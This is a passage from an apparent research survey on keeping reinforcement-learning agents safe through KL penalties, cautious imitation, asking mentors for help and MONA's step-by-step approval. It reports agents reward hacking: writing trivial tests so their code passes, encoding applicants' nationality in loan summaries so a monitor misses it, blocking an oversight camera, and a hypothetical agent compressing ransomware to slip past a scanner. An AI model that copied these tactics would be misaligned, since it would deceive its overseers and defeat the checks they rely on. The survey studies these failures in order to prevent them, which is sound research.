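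2. For each program in the imitator's collection, write a variant that makes the same predictions until $E$ happens and then predicts that the person will follow $\pi^*$.
3. The variant is at most $\Delta$ bits longer, so its starting weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's.
4. Both programs make identical predictions until $E$, so no amount of data changes this ratio.
5. When $E$ happens, the variants together hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives every course of action at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that $\pi^*$ gives it.

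The divergence of $\pi^*$ from the imitator is therefore at most $\Delta$ bits, where

$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi) + d.$$

Here $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes its argument, $U$ is the reward function, and $d$ is a constant for the search procedure and a few other instructions. The third term covers the search's threshold for accepting a plan, which is the target value $v$ times the probability $\xi$ that the imitator's model gave to the history so far. One bit is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, so the limit is $0.69\,\Delta$ nats. The printed theorem divides by $\log 2$ instead of multiplying, so its limit is correct but about twice as large as necessary.

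If the extra instructions took 100 bits, 69 nats would be enough for the agent to follow a near-optimal policy for the rest of its run. An average allowance of 0.01 nats per word adds up to that in about 7,000 words. Copying the imitator uses none of the allowance, so the agent could do that until $E$ happened and save the whole allowance for afterwards.

More demonstrations hardly help. They affect the limit only because the simplest events have usually already happened in a long record, which makes $K(E)$ larger. But some simple event is always still to come, such as the step counter reaching another round number. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, whose developers keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

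The theorem shows that there is a near-optimal policy that incurs only a small penalty. This is dangerous only if near-maximal reward requires something bad, such as seizing control of the reward signal, and the agent can find such a policy. Solomonoff induction is also impossible to compute, and a trained network might never consider the variants. Cohen and colleagues answer that Solomonoff induction represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so a flaw in it should worry anyone whose networks are becoming more careful. If they are right, improving the usual kind of imitation won't solve the problem.

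### The silent teacher

To find out whether real models behave similarly, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in written conversations. The language model Mixtral-8x7B played the student and also served as the agent's base policy. A second program rated how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

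An ordinary per-token penalty was hard to tune. Once the agent had found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything. The researchers instead designed a network that limited the agent's total divergence in each conversation, to 10 nats for some agents and 20 for others.

The agents, acting as the teacher, learned to say nothing. The student then often says nothing either, and an empty reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5. Because empty turns are short, the teacher can collect many of these rewards before the conversation ends. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it early to establish the silence. Staying silent then used very little more, because the base model assigned high probability to further silence. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more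 turns. With 10 nats, the budget was too small for the agent to change the spacing or reliably keep the student silent, but it used almost all of the budget trying and had some success.

The researchers also doubled the length of the conversations while keeping the total budget the same, which halved the divergence allowed per token. Empty turns stayed about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20.

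Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers, the rate that corresponds to 10 nats, would keep answering a student's remarks with silence. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the model that imitates people but diverged from real people by more than 10 nats. This is a guess, since nobody can measure the agent's divergence from the people who wrote the training data.

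They also had GPT-3.5 Turbo compare pairs of conversations. The table gives the share of comparisons that the agent named first won:

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10-nat agent against base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% | 14.3% |

The margins of error are 2 to 5 percentage points, so the ranking is clear even though the judge is weak by current standards. More optimisation made the teacher worse and its behaviour simpler.

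The experiment leaves one step of the theory untested. In the theorem, a near-optimal policy is simple because a short program can define it as whatever earns the most reward. Silence is simple whether or not it earns reward. The experiment therefore shows that an optimiser can, with little penalty, steer an imitation into simple behaviour that no teacher would show, but not that it can do so with an elaborate plan whose only short description is that it maximises reward. Demonstrating that would require a base model that could anticipate such a plan, and Cohen and colleagues consider both Mixtral and their training process too weak.

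### Taking the lowest plausible probability

An imitator can avoid this problem by taking only actions that every plausible model of the person allows. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes such an imitator, which applies to models of a person the same kind of pessimism that Cohen and Hutter's 2020 agent applies to models of the world.

The imitator keeps only the plausible models of the person. It selects them with the same $\alpha$ rule that Bengio and colleagues' harm test uses to select theories, so a smaller $\alpha$ keeps more models. It then takes each action with the lowest probability that any kept model gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person to choose.

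In this invented example, the first model is correct, and D is a reward hack that the person never commits:

| Action | Model 1 (60%) | Model 2 (30%) | Model 3 (10%) | Weighted average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| D | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Ask the person | | | | | 0.20 |

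An ordinary Bayesian imitator uses the weighted average, and an optimiser that took D every time would have a KL divergence of $\ln(1/0.03) \approx 3.5$ nats from that average. If the lowest probabilities were used instead, taking D even once would make the divergence infinite.

In their later paper on KL penalties, Cohen and colleagues propose this imitator as a base policy. Write $b_\alpha$ for the lowest probabilities and $\tau$ for the person's real ones. As long as the correct model is among those kept, $b_\alpha(a) \le \tau(a)$ for every action. Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger result, so for any policy $\pi$

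$$\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{b_\alpha(a)} \;\ge\; \sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}.$$

An agent within 10 nats of this imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the person. In the example, an agent that always takes A is 0.69 nats from the imitator and 0.51 nats from the person. As in the harm test, the chance that the correct model ever drops out of the kept set is at most $\alpha$ divided by that model's prior probability.

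Cohen and colleagues let the optimiser leave some decisions open, ideally for the person to make. It needs this option because the lowest probabilities can add up to less than 1. In the example they add up to only 0.8, so any policy that always picks an action itself is at least $\ln(1/0.8) \approx 0.22$ nats away. A hundred such decisions would use up 22 nats before the agent had improved on anything.

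This base policy removes only the errors of imitation. If the person does occasionally take D, the optimiser may still make D much more common, just as it could with a perfect copy of the person. The restriction also limits how far the agent can exceed human performance, though Cohen and colleagues expect it to allow moderately superhuman results.

No one has tested the proposal, because the imitator is impossible to compute in practice. A group of networks might approximate the kept models, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every relevant possibility.

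### How often the imitator asks

The plausible models come to agree as the imitator learns, so it asks less and less. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda simulated a travel agency with three fussy clients. When a client wants a restaurant, an employee answers four yes-or-no questions, such as whether it should have a Michelin star. For each client, each answer is "yes" with a probability of one third, two thirds or 1, which gives 531,441 possible models of the employee. A client quits once the recommendations clearly follow the wrong probabilities, so a client who always wants a Michelin star quits after one restaurant without one.

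In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked the employee an average of about 487 times per run, and no client ever quit. Clients wanted a restaurant in three eighths of the steps, and the imitator asked in about 4% of those steps. After 1,000 steps of one run, the plausible models still assigned one set of answers probabilities between 11% and 44%, and the imitator used the lowest, 11%.

For the general case, Cohen and colleagues prove a limit on the chance $\theta_t$ of asking at step $t$:

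$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3\right] \le \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

Here $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions and $w$ is the prior probability of the correct model. The sum is finite, so the chance of asking must go to zero, but the number of questions can still grow without limit. For example, if $\theta_t$ were $1/\sqrt{t}$, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the imitator would ask roughly 2,000 questions in its first million steps.

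The limit is far too high to be useful in practice. For the travel agency, with equal starting weights and the $\alpha = 10^{-14}$ used in the simulation, it is about $2 \times 10^{50}$. Reducing $\alpha$ by a factor of ten makes the correct model less likely to drop out, but it also multiplies the limit by a thousand. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether a better limit is possible. The simulation suggests that the actual figure can be small, but it has only 12 unknown numbers, and one of its models is exactly right.

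Asking also keeps rare events rare. At any step, no action is more than $1+\theta_t$ times as likely as it would be if the person acted alone, because the imitator's own share can't exceed the person's probability and the person's choices add $\theta_t$ times that probability. These factors multiply over a long run, and the limit that Cohen and colleagues prove for whole runs is weak. It falls only with a power of the logarithm of an event's probability, so an event must be extremely rare when the person acts alone for the limit to be useful. But if the person would never cause an event, the imitator won't either, as long as the correct model is in the kept set.

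These results require that one of the models match the person exactly and that the environment respond to the imitator's actions as it would to the person's. The second condition fails if, for example, a client objects to dealing with a machine. Unlike earlier theory on imitation, the results don't assume that the world restarts, which would in effect give a driving agent a new car after every crash.

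### Advisors who avoid traps

An agent that only copies a person can't do better than the person. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019), the agent learns from an advisor which actions are safe, then chooses among them by expected reward.

Kosoy starts from the problem of traps, which are states that permanently destroy value. Suppose one of two actions brings a reward of 1 at every step and the other leads to a state where the reward is zero forever. An agent that doesn't know which is which can't safely find out by trial and error. Common training methods avoid the problem by assuming that there are no traps or that the agent can start again. An agent that keeps exploring at random will eventually fall into every trap it encounters.

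Kosoy's agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each combining a model of the environment with a model of the advisor. It draws one hypothesis at random according to their current probabilities and follows the best policy under it for a fixed number of steps. It also discards hypotheses that have become very improbable. Before each action, the agent checks whether any remaining hypothesis gives the advisor no chance of taking that action in the current state. If one does, the agent delegates the decision to the advisor.

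The advisor must never enter a trap, and in every state it must take the best action with probability greater than some small $\varepsilon$. It can otherwise choose poorly, and where there are no traps, an advisor that chose actions at random would be good enough.

If the agent plans about $H$ steps ahead, the limit on its average loss compared with the best policy shrinks in proportion to $H^{-1/4}$, and the limit on the number of delegations grows in proportion to $H^{1/4}$. Planning 10,000 times further ahead therefore multiplies the limit on delegations by only ten. However, the limits also grow with the number of hypotheses raised to the power 1.5, ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof covers only environments with finitely many states.

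The weakness of this approach is that the advisor must never enter a trap. If the advisor makes a fatal mistake in one of a thousand cases, that action passes the agent's safety test. An agent that expects a high reward from the action will then take it whenever it can, much as a KL-penalised agent with a small penalty takes D.

### Asking in unfamiliar states

In an environment with finitely many states, an agent can eventually ask about all of them. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) considers environments in which an agent may never see the same state twice. At each step, the agent can act alone or ask a mentor, and each action has some chance of causing an irreparable catastrophe. The agent never observes that chance and learns only from the mentor's answers.

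To learn from the mentor's past answers, the agent has to apply them to similar states. Plaut and colleagues assume that if the agent uses the mentor's action from one state in another, the extra risk is at most $L$ times the distance between the states. They call this local generalisation.

Even with this assumption, some mentors are too irregular to learn from. Suppose the states form a line with 10,000 sections, and each section has its own correct action out of two, so learning the answer for one section doesn't help with the others. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section but has a one in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in the middle. An agent that acts for a million steps but has asked about only 1,000 sections must guess in the other 9,000 and will be wrong about 450,000 times. The average risk of each mistake is one in 40,000, so the agent has only about a 0.001%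 chance of avoiding catastrophe, although the mentor is perfectly safe. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case, an agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

The result changes if the mentor follows a rule from a family that an ordinary algorithm could learn in a setting where mistakes are harmless. The agent runs such an algorithm and occasionally asks the mentor at random times, using the answers to improve it. It also asks whenever it is about to take an action that the mentor has not recommended in any nearby state. Learning keeps the number of mistakes low, and asking in unfamiliar states limits the harm from each one. As the run gets longer, the agent's chance of catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and its rate of asking approaches zero.

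Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to earning reward. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would earn from the same starting state, so an agent that wrecks its car is still measured against a mentor who may have avoided the wreck. They prove that the agent's average reward catches up with the mentor's while the rate at which it asks for help goes to zero.

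The time this takes depends on the number of dimensions $n$, meaning how many numbers it takes to describe a state. Over $T$ steps, the limit on the share of steps with a question shrinks roughly in proportion to $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, as does the limit on the average loss of reward. Ignoring constants, this gives:

| Dimensions | Limit after a million steps | Steps until the limit is 10% |
|---|---|---|
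| 1 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 10 | 53% | $10^{22}$ |
| 100 | 93% | $10^{202}$ |

These are worst-case limits, and a real agent might ask far less often. Plaut and colleagues expect that recorded demonstrations would help a lot, because the agent would no longer have to ask about every region of the state space. But for anything as complicated as a computer screen, the theorem itself gives no reason to expect fewer questions within a realistic time.

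The agent must also measure the distance between states perfectly, which is equivalent to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has one. Two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide, usually carry a similar risk of cancer. But if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a distance measure based on width would wrongly treat the spots as alike, and the agent would fail to ask for help when it needed it.

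### Doing nothing as the default

A mentor may also be unavailable, or too expensive to provide for every deployed agent. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no one to ask but can always abstain. Abstaining earns a reward of zero, while following an existing policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy is known to work in a familiar situation, and its reward can change only at a limited rate as the situation becomes less familiar.

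An agent that always acts on its first step, however unfamiliar the situation, can have an infinite expected loss, but only if very unfamiliar situations are common enough that their average distance from the familiar one is infinite. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm acts only within a trusted region around the familiar situation, and stops acting in any part of that region where the evidence shows the policy does harm. If the situations come independently from a fixed distribution, the average loss compared with perfect choices goes to zero.

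But an agent that abstains doesn't learn what would have happened if it had acted. Suppose every situation it meets is 1,000 units from the familiar one, and the policy earns either 1 each time or −999 each time. One attempt could lose 999, while abstaining for 1,000 steps could forgo 1,000. Liaw and Plaut prove that when all situations are this unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee that the average loss goes to zero. They conclude that the agent's only safe choice is to abstain every time.

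One proposal for more general AI systems likewise makes inaction the permanent fallback. The system would compare each plan with learned descriptions of unacceptable behaviour, such as causing destruction, displeasing its supervisor or changing its own motivation. It could carry out only plans that matched every description by less than, say, 1%. If no plan passed, it would do nothing. The designers would be responsible for keeping it away from jobs where hesitation is dangerous, such as driving a car or running an electricity grid.

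A system that does nothing too often is useless, and its developers would be tempted to loosen the thresholds until it became productive, perhaps so far that they no longer provided any safety. Under the proposal, the system therefore asks for clarification. It might phrase its question to get a particular answer, so it would decide only when to ask, and a separate mechanism would send its internal data for people to inspect. People would need much better tools for reading that data than they have now.

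The main objection is that inaction has consequences too. Suppose the system knows that its behaviour will determine which of two new AI designs a company releases, and that either would change the world in ways nobody can predict. Doing nothing would still lead to one of the two releases. In more ordinary cases, a surgical robot that stops halfway through an operation may kill the patient, and a car that stops in the fast lane may cause a crash.

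This matters for any guarantee that depends on a safe default. Liaw and Plaut assume that abstaining never does harm, and the controller that adjusts its penalty weight after each step relies on the same assumption about its default action. Designers can choose a better default for some jobs, such as having a car pull over instead of stopping immediately. But whether pulling over is safe depends on the road and traffic, so designers again need a model of the environment that is reliable in unfamiliar situations.

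## Training on an overseer's approval of each step

In approval-based training, an overseer rates each step an agent proposes before the agent takes it, and the rating becomes part of the agent's reward. This training doesn't hold the agent close to a base policy.

### The action an overseer would rate highest

The idea goes back to a 2014 essay by Christiano, available on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*. The agent estimates how the overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. The overseer rarely has to rate anything, because the agent predicts the ratings. One person can therefore oversee many agents, and an agent can act in a fraction of a second on its prediction of what that person would say after hours of thought.

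An approval-directed agent takes an action only if the action looks good to both the agent and the overseer, so the weaker of the two limits how good its decisions can be. In chess, it plays the moves that the overseer would approve of, which may not be the moves that win. Christiano suggested that the overseer could instead rate much smaller decisions, such as which line of play the program should examine next. If the program makes billions of such decisions and each reflects careful thought, the whole system could be much smarter than the overseer. The overseer could also get help from assistants, powerful computers or earlier approval-directed agents.

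Christiano expected mistakes in the set-up to do little harm. If the overseer is apathetic and rates actions superficially, the agent works half-heartedly, and someone soon notices. An agent with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, has a reason to hide the problem from the people who could correct it.

How cautiously the agent acts still depends on how the overseer rates actions. In one of Christiano's examples, an agent thinks that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer always rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so the agent drives across. Christiano proposed that the overseer judge actions by what the agent knew at the time and make the ratings reflect how bad each outcome would be. If the overseer rated driving onto a collapsing bridge −1,000, the expected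 rating for crossing would be about −9, and the agent would take the detour.

Christiano was less sure whether approval could also direct an agent's internal decisions. To predict the overseer's ratings, the agent might choose its calculations in pursuit of a goal, such as making accurate predictions, and it would then contain the kind of goal-directed system the proposal is meant to avoid. Christiano answered that the overseer's approval could guide those choices too, but he left open whether anyone could build such an agent.

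### Removing the reward for setting up a hack

Farquhar and colleagues turned a similar idea into a practical training method. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Myopic optimisation means training each action only on its own immediate reward. To make the agent useful on long tasks, an overseer adds approval, an estimate of how much the action will help later on. Where ordinary RL maximises the expected sum of present and future rewards, MONA maximises at step $t$ only

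$$r^I_t + r^A_t,$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ the approval. The agent can still learn to work towards distant results, but only where the overseer expects its steps to help.

Suppose the proxy reward in the five-action table is the immediate reward. An overseer who sees the full harm in D, the reward hack, gives it an approval of −36, which lowers its total from 6 to −30. If the overseer gives the other actions zero approval, E has the highest total and the agent gets a true value of 5. The overseer doesn't need to estimate the harm accurately, because any deduction of more than 1 puts E ahead of D. But if the overseer mistakes D for a harmless action, the agent takes D every time and gets a true value of −30.

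MONA fails here if the overseer is fooled, because D is a single-step reward hack, one undesired action that receives a high reward. A chatbot's flattering reply is another example. MONA is designed to prevent multi-step reward hacks, in which the agent follows an undesired strategy with at least two steps that are each necessary for the high total reward, but none sufficient on its own.

Suppose an agent writes tests for a program, then writes the program and runs those tests on it. The tests bring a small reward for being correct, and the program earns a reward for the share of tests it passes. These rewards are invented:

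| Tests the agent writes | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied and demanding | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Very easy | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 |

Ordinary RL trains the agent's choice of tests on the total reward, so the agent learns to write easy ones. MONA trains that choice only on the reward for the tests themselves, so the agent learns to write the alternative, which gets 0.09 while the easy tests get 0.08. This works as long as the overseer likes the easy tests slightly less than the alternative, even if they don't realise that easy tests are the start of a hack.

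Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this using causal diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what. By their definition, an agent has an incentive to control something if its action can affect its score through that thing. Under ordinary RL, an action affects the next state and, through it, later states and their rewards. Those rewards all count towards the score, so the agent has an incentive to control both the states and the rewards. Under MONA, later rewards don't count towards the score for the present action, so the agent has no incentive to control them. It still has an incentive to control the overseer's approval of that action, for example by making a bad action look good.

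This matters most when developers rely on a monitor. In an example from the paper, an agent trained to make money discovers that it can send ransomware by email, and a scanner catches the malicious code. If developers penalize the agent for setting off the scanner in ordinary RL, it might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. MONA gives the agent no incentive to learn this, because compressing the code doesn't make the step look more useful to the overseer. This holds even if the overseer has never considered that compression could hide the code from the scanner.

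MONA can also do better than imitation. Suppose the approval for an action is the future reward that an expert would earn by taking over afterwards. At each step, the agent picks the action with the highest approval, and the expert's own choice is always among the options. Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an agent earns at least as much reward as the expert. They also prove that MONA finds the best possible policy if the approval is the future reward that this policy would earn. When the reward is wrong, that policy may be a reward hack, so training on one step at a time provides no safety unless the approval comes from a suitable source.

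### Writing tests and then code

In the first of three experiments, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a small programming problem and then wrote the program. A fixed copy of the model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but it was not told to consider whether they covered the whole problem. The reward for the program was the share of those ten tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers left room for training to improve it by telling it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions.

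Ordinary RL and MONA used the same rewards. The only difference was that ordinary RL also credited the tests with the reward the program earned later. The researchers trained ten agents with each method.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agents were cheating. For a problem that asked for a program to sort a list of numbers, one agent wrote the same test ten times, checking that the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 came back unchanged. Its program returned whatever list it received. Later in training, the ordinary agents mostly wrote programs that always gave the same answer. They earned high rewards but did badly on good tests the researchers had withheld. The MONA agents earned lower rewards but did better on those tests. For the sorting problem, a MONA agent used Python's built-in sorting function.

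It isn't obvious that MONA should have worked here, because easy tests can be correct, and a rater that checked only correctness would have given them full marks. Filan raises this problem in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, a 2025 interview with one of the researchers. Lindner replied that the model didn't tend to write such tests at the start, and that MONA gave it no incentive to start. He also suspected that the rater scored varied tests slightly higher, although nobody had told it to. The team didn't try a rater that checked only correctness, so the experiment doesn't show what MONA does when the first step of a hack looks as good as honest work.

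MONA didn't remove the incentive for a single-step hack in this task. An agent could write a program that listed the expected answer to each test, and sometimes did. The penalty for long programs, which isn't part of MONA, removed that incentive.

### Loan decisions

In the second experiment, the agent summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected the applicant on the basis of the summary alone. The researchers invented the applications so that the "correct" decision depended entirely on nationality: accept if the applicant was Welsh, reject if English. Checking whether the applicant's income exceeded their expenses gave the same answer in 70% of cases. The agent earned 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most

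$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4.$$

The researchers wanted the agent to ignore nationality, and a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned it or alluded to it.

The five agents trained with ordinary RL scored well above 0.4, while the five MONA agents scored about 0.4, yet the monitor found almost nothing to penalise in the ordinary agents. To find out why the ordinary agents scored higher, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary agents' accuracy dropped sharply, while the MONA agents' accuracy barely changed. The ordinary agents had learned to convey nationality through subtle differences in how they described similar applicants.

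The monitor's penalty apparently didn't cause this concealment. In one run, a sign error rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, but the agent still conveyed the information only indirectly. The researchers think the model already tended to avoid the subject before RL, so it discovered indirect methods first. So developers can't assume that an agent will reason openly just because they don't punish it for doing so.

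The researchers also tested whether this was a multi-step hack by giving the agents' summaries to a fixed model that had not taken part in the training. Early in training, the fixed model used the hidden information nearly as much as the agent did, which suggests that the summaries would have influenced any reader. Later, the agent did considerably better, so it had learned both to write the hidden signal and to read it.

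MONA removes only the reward for writing the signal. If a summary happened to contain a trace of nationality, MONA would still reward the agent for using it in its decision. When Filan pointed this out, Lindner agreed that stronger training might have produced this problem. The problem is most likely when the useful secret is a single fact with two possible values, as here, because an agent is less likely to leave usable traces of a complicated secret by accident.

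### A camera that the agent can block

The third experiment used a four-by-four grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per step. The researchers wanted only one box in the hole, and the run ended as soon as the camera saw one fall in. But the agent could first block the camera's view with a box, then put both boxes in the hole and collect almost twice the reward.

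To simulate an overseer, Farquhar and colleagues calculated a policy that pushes in one box and stops. The approval for each step was this policy's expected future value after that step. Blocking the camera doesn't help a policy that pushes in only one box, so it brought no extra approval.

In this small world, the researchers could vary how many steps ahead the agent optimised, from 1, which is MONA, to 50, which is ordinary RL. With short horizons the agent did the task as intended, and with long ones it blocked the camera. When they added random errors to the approval, the one-step agent failed more often, but looking a few more steps ahead compensated for the errors without leading to the hack. Lindner described the usable range as roughly 5 to 15 steps.

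The agent could plan further ahead without cheating when the hack was more complicated, as in a version with semi-transparent boxes, where it needed up to three of them to block the camera. In practice, a designer doesn't know how many steps the shortest hack takes and has to guess conservatively.

A longer horizon usually makes an agent more capable, but there are exceptions. Suppose one route brings rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and another brings −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first route because 1 is more than −1. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9 and takes the second, which is worse overall. An agent that looks three steps ahead compares 91 with −91 and takes the first. For the same reason, nobody can prove that a short-sighted agent never reward hacks, since the first step of a hack may look attractive for some other reason. Farquhar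 and colleagues consider such accidents much less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks.

MONA also worked on a neural network that had already learned to cheat by blocking the camera every time. MONA trained it to push in a single box instead, so the method's success in this task doesn't depend on preventing the agent from discovering the hack.

Lindner acknowledged that the random errors were a mild test of the overseer. Random errors rarely favour every step of a complicated hack, whereas a consistent bias might. The researchers also designed all three tasks around a hack they already knew about. Another task, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, was inconclusive because ordinary RL never settled on the collusion that MONA was supposed to prevent. Lindner told Filan that the team had hoped for more realistic demonstrations, but that the language-model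 agents available at the time explored too poorly for RL to work on harder tasks.

### Why the overseer should not look at the outcome

MONA can fail to prevent reward hacking when each step is rated by what it leads to, which is the most obvious way to rate it. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers gave each summary to a fixed model, which decided on the loan, and used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary. The agent learned to write summaries that swayed the fixed model according to the applicant's nationality, and changing the nationality once again changed the decisions. MONA rewarded this hack much as ordinary RL did, because each summary's immediate reward now included the result of the next step.

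Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways of producing approval, which they rank roughly from safest to least safe:

1. The overseer imagines completing the task themselves after the agent's step and approves if the step would help. The agent can then learn only steps that would fit into the overseer's own plans.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on, but doesn't watch it do so. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right choice in many cases, and their main experiments with language models use it.
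3. The overseer relies on a better forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. Traders might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary and correctly predict a high reward without telling the overseer why.
4. The overseer actually completes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and approves according to the result. The agent can benefit by steering the overseer into finishing a hack unawares, as it did with the fixed model.
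5. The agent completes the task in a simulator, and the overseer approves according to the result. The incentives are almost those of ordinary RL, except that the agent gains nothing from hacks that depend on features missing from the simulator.
6. The agent completes the task in the real world, and the overseer calculates the approval from the rewards it earned. This is ordinary RL under another name.

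The ranking is based mainly on arguments about incentives. The loan variant supports ranking the fourth method low, but Farquhar and colleagues leave comparing all six methods in a realistic task to later work.

Designers must also decide how much work counts as one step. MONA doesn't prevent hacks within a step, so each step has to be small enough that the overseer can judge it and the agent can't do serious damage. Lindner gave the example of an agent with a day-long research task. An overseer might let it work for an hour and then judge whether its approach is good, instead of rating the final result. For a far more capable agent, even an hour might be too long. Ordinary RLHF treats a chatbot's whole reply as one step, so Lindner considers it close to MONA already.

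### A learned overseer in the camera task

In the camera task, the researchers computed the simulated overseer's approval from a policy that already did the task perfectly, which gave the overseer an unrealistic advantage. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced this overseer with one that learned from examples. One classifier estimated the probability that a step belonged to intended behaviour, another the probability that it belonged to a hack, and the approval was the first probability minus the second.

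| Training method | Hacking | Intended behaviour | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL, original run | 91.5% | 7.7% | about 1,000,000 |
| MONA with exact approval, original run | 0% | 99.9% | about 1,000,000 |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

The first two rows come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released with their code. Heath confirmed what those data show but did not repeat the full training, so the figures aren't an independent replication.

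With learned approval, the agent never hacked, but it usually failed to do the task. The gap between 99.9% and 11.9% doesn't measure how much a learned overseer hurts performance, because the original run was about 650 times as long. Heath's new runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, and most configurations had only one run. Heath notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. With more training, the agent might have learned to do the task or to block the camera.

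The classifiers also sidestep the problem MONA is meant to solve. Training the second one requires labelled examples of hacking, and a designer who can label those examples could penalise them directly. A better test would use an overseer who doesn't know that blocking the camera is a hack and who makes consistent, human-like mistakes about which steps are useful.

### When the overseer sees the result but not the route

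In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that approval can reward deceptive plans even if the agent is trained to look only one step ahead. To judge an early step, an overseer has to imagine what follows, and the imagined future can mislead them just as a real one can. Filan recounts Ngo's example of an agent that writes a book one paragraph at a time. The overseer reads the first paragraph, imagines the finished book and approves because it will sell well. The imagined book contains pro-AI propaganda, but the overseer finds it persuasive or doesn't recognise it as propaganda, so their approval rewards the opening of a manipulative book.

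Lindner accepted that such a plan could earn the highest approval, but doubted that training would lead a model to it. Training changes a model gradually, by reinforcing things it already sometimes does. Lindner thought that Ngo's argument depends on a model that already makes long-term plans against its overseer, and that MONA gives a model no incentive to start making such plans.

Filan replied with a deliberately far-fetched case in which gradual changes are enough. An AI system that makes chemicals happens to produce one that leaves the overseer slightly woozy and contented. The overseer predicts that they will like the chemical after trying it, takes this as a good sign, and approves now. A slightly stronger version then earns slightly more approval, and so on. Lindner did not object to the logic but said the question was how often a step that looks good now also happens to prepare a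 later hack. He also pointed out that the overseer's rating depends partly on a future outcome that the agent has corrupted, which is the flaw in the lower-ranked ways of producing approval.

From cases like this, Filan concluded that the danger is greatest for an overseer with a moderate amount of foresight:

| Does the overseer foresee the good result? | Does the overseer foresee the bad route to it? | Response to the first step of a hack |
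|---|---|---|
| No | No | No special approval |
| Yes | No | Approval |
| Yes | Yes | Disapproval |

MONA fails when the overseer foresees that a step will lead to a good result but not how the plan will achieve it. An overseer who didn't foresee the result would have no reason to favour the step, and one who foresaw the whole plan would reject it. Giving an overseer better forecasts could therefore make training less safe, if the forecasts cover how well a plan will turn out but not how it will get there.

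Lindner agreed with this analysis but expected the middle case to be uncommon, because a person who thinks through a plan will usually either miss the hack or see what is wrong with it. Lindner conceded that a prediction market could fail in this way, because some traders may know that a plan will succeed without caring how.

Filan thought that it could happen to an individual too. Suppose the agent proposes to set up a company or write a program that will pursue some target. The overseer can see that the target is good and that the company or program will probably reach it, but not what it will do along the way. A rule could forbid overseers to approve such steps, but the steps are hard to define, since even asking a friend for help sets another mind to work on a goal. Lindner replied that an overseer who approves on these grounds is in effect rewarding the outcome in advance. Lindner said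 that a designer has to prevent this when choosing how to produce approval, but didn't know of a general way to do so.

Even a perfect source of approval would control only what training rewards. Farquhar and colleagues warn that an agent may pursue a multi-step hack for reasons unrelated to the rewards it received under MONA. For instance, if developers give a model a lasting character, the model might act on that character's goals over many steps. MONA would not have encouraged this, but the overseer would still have to detect the plan while judging one step at a time.

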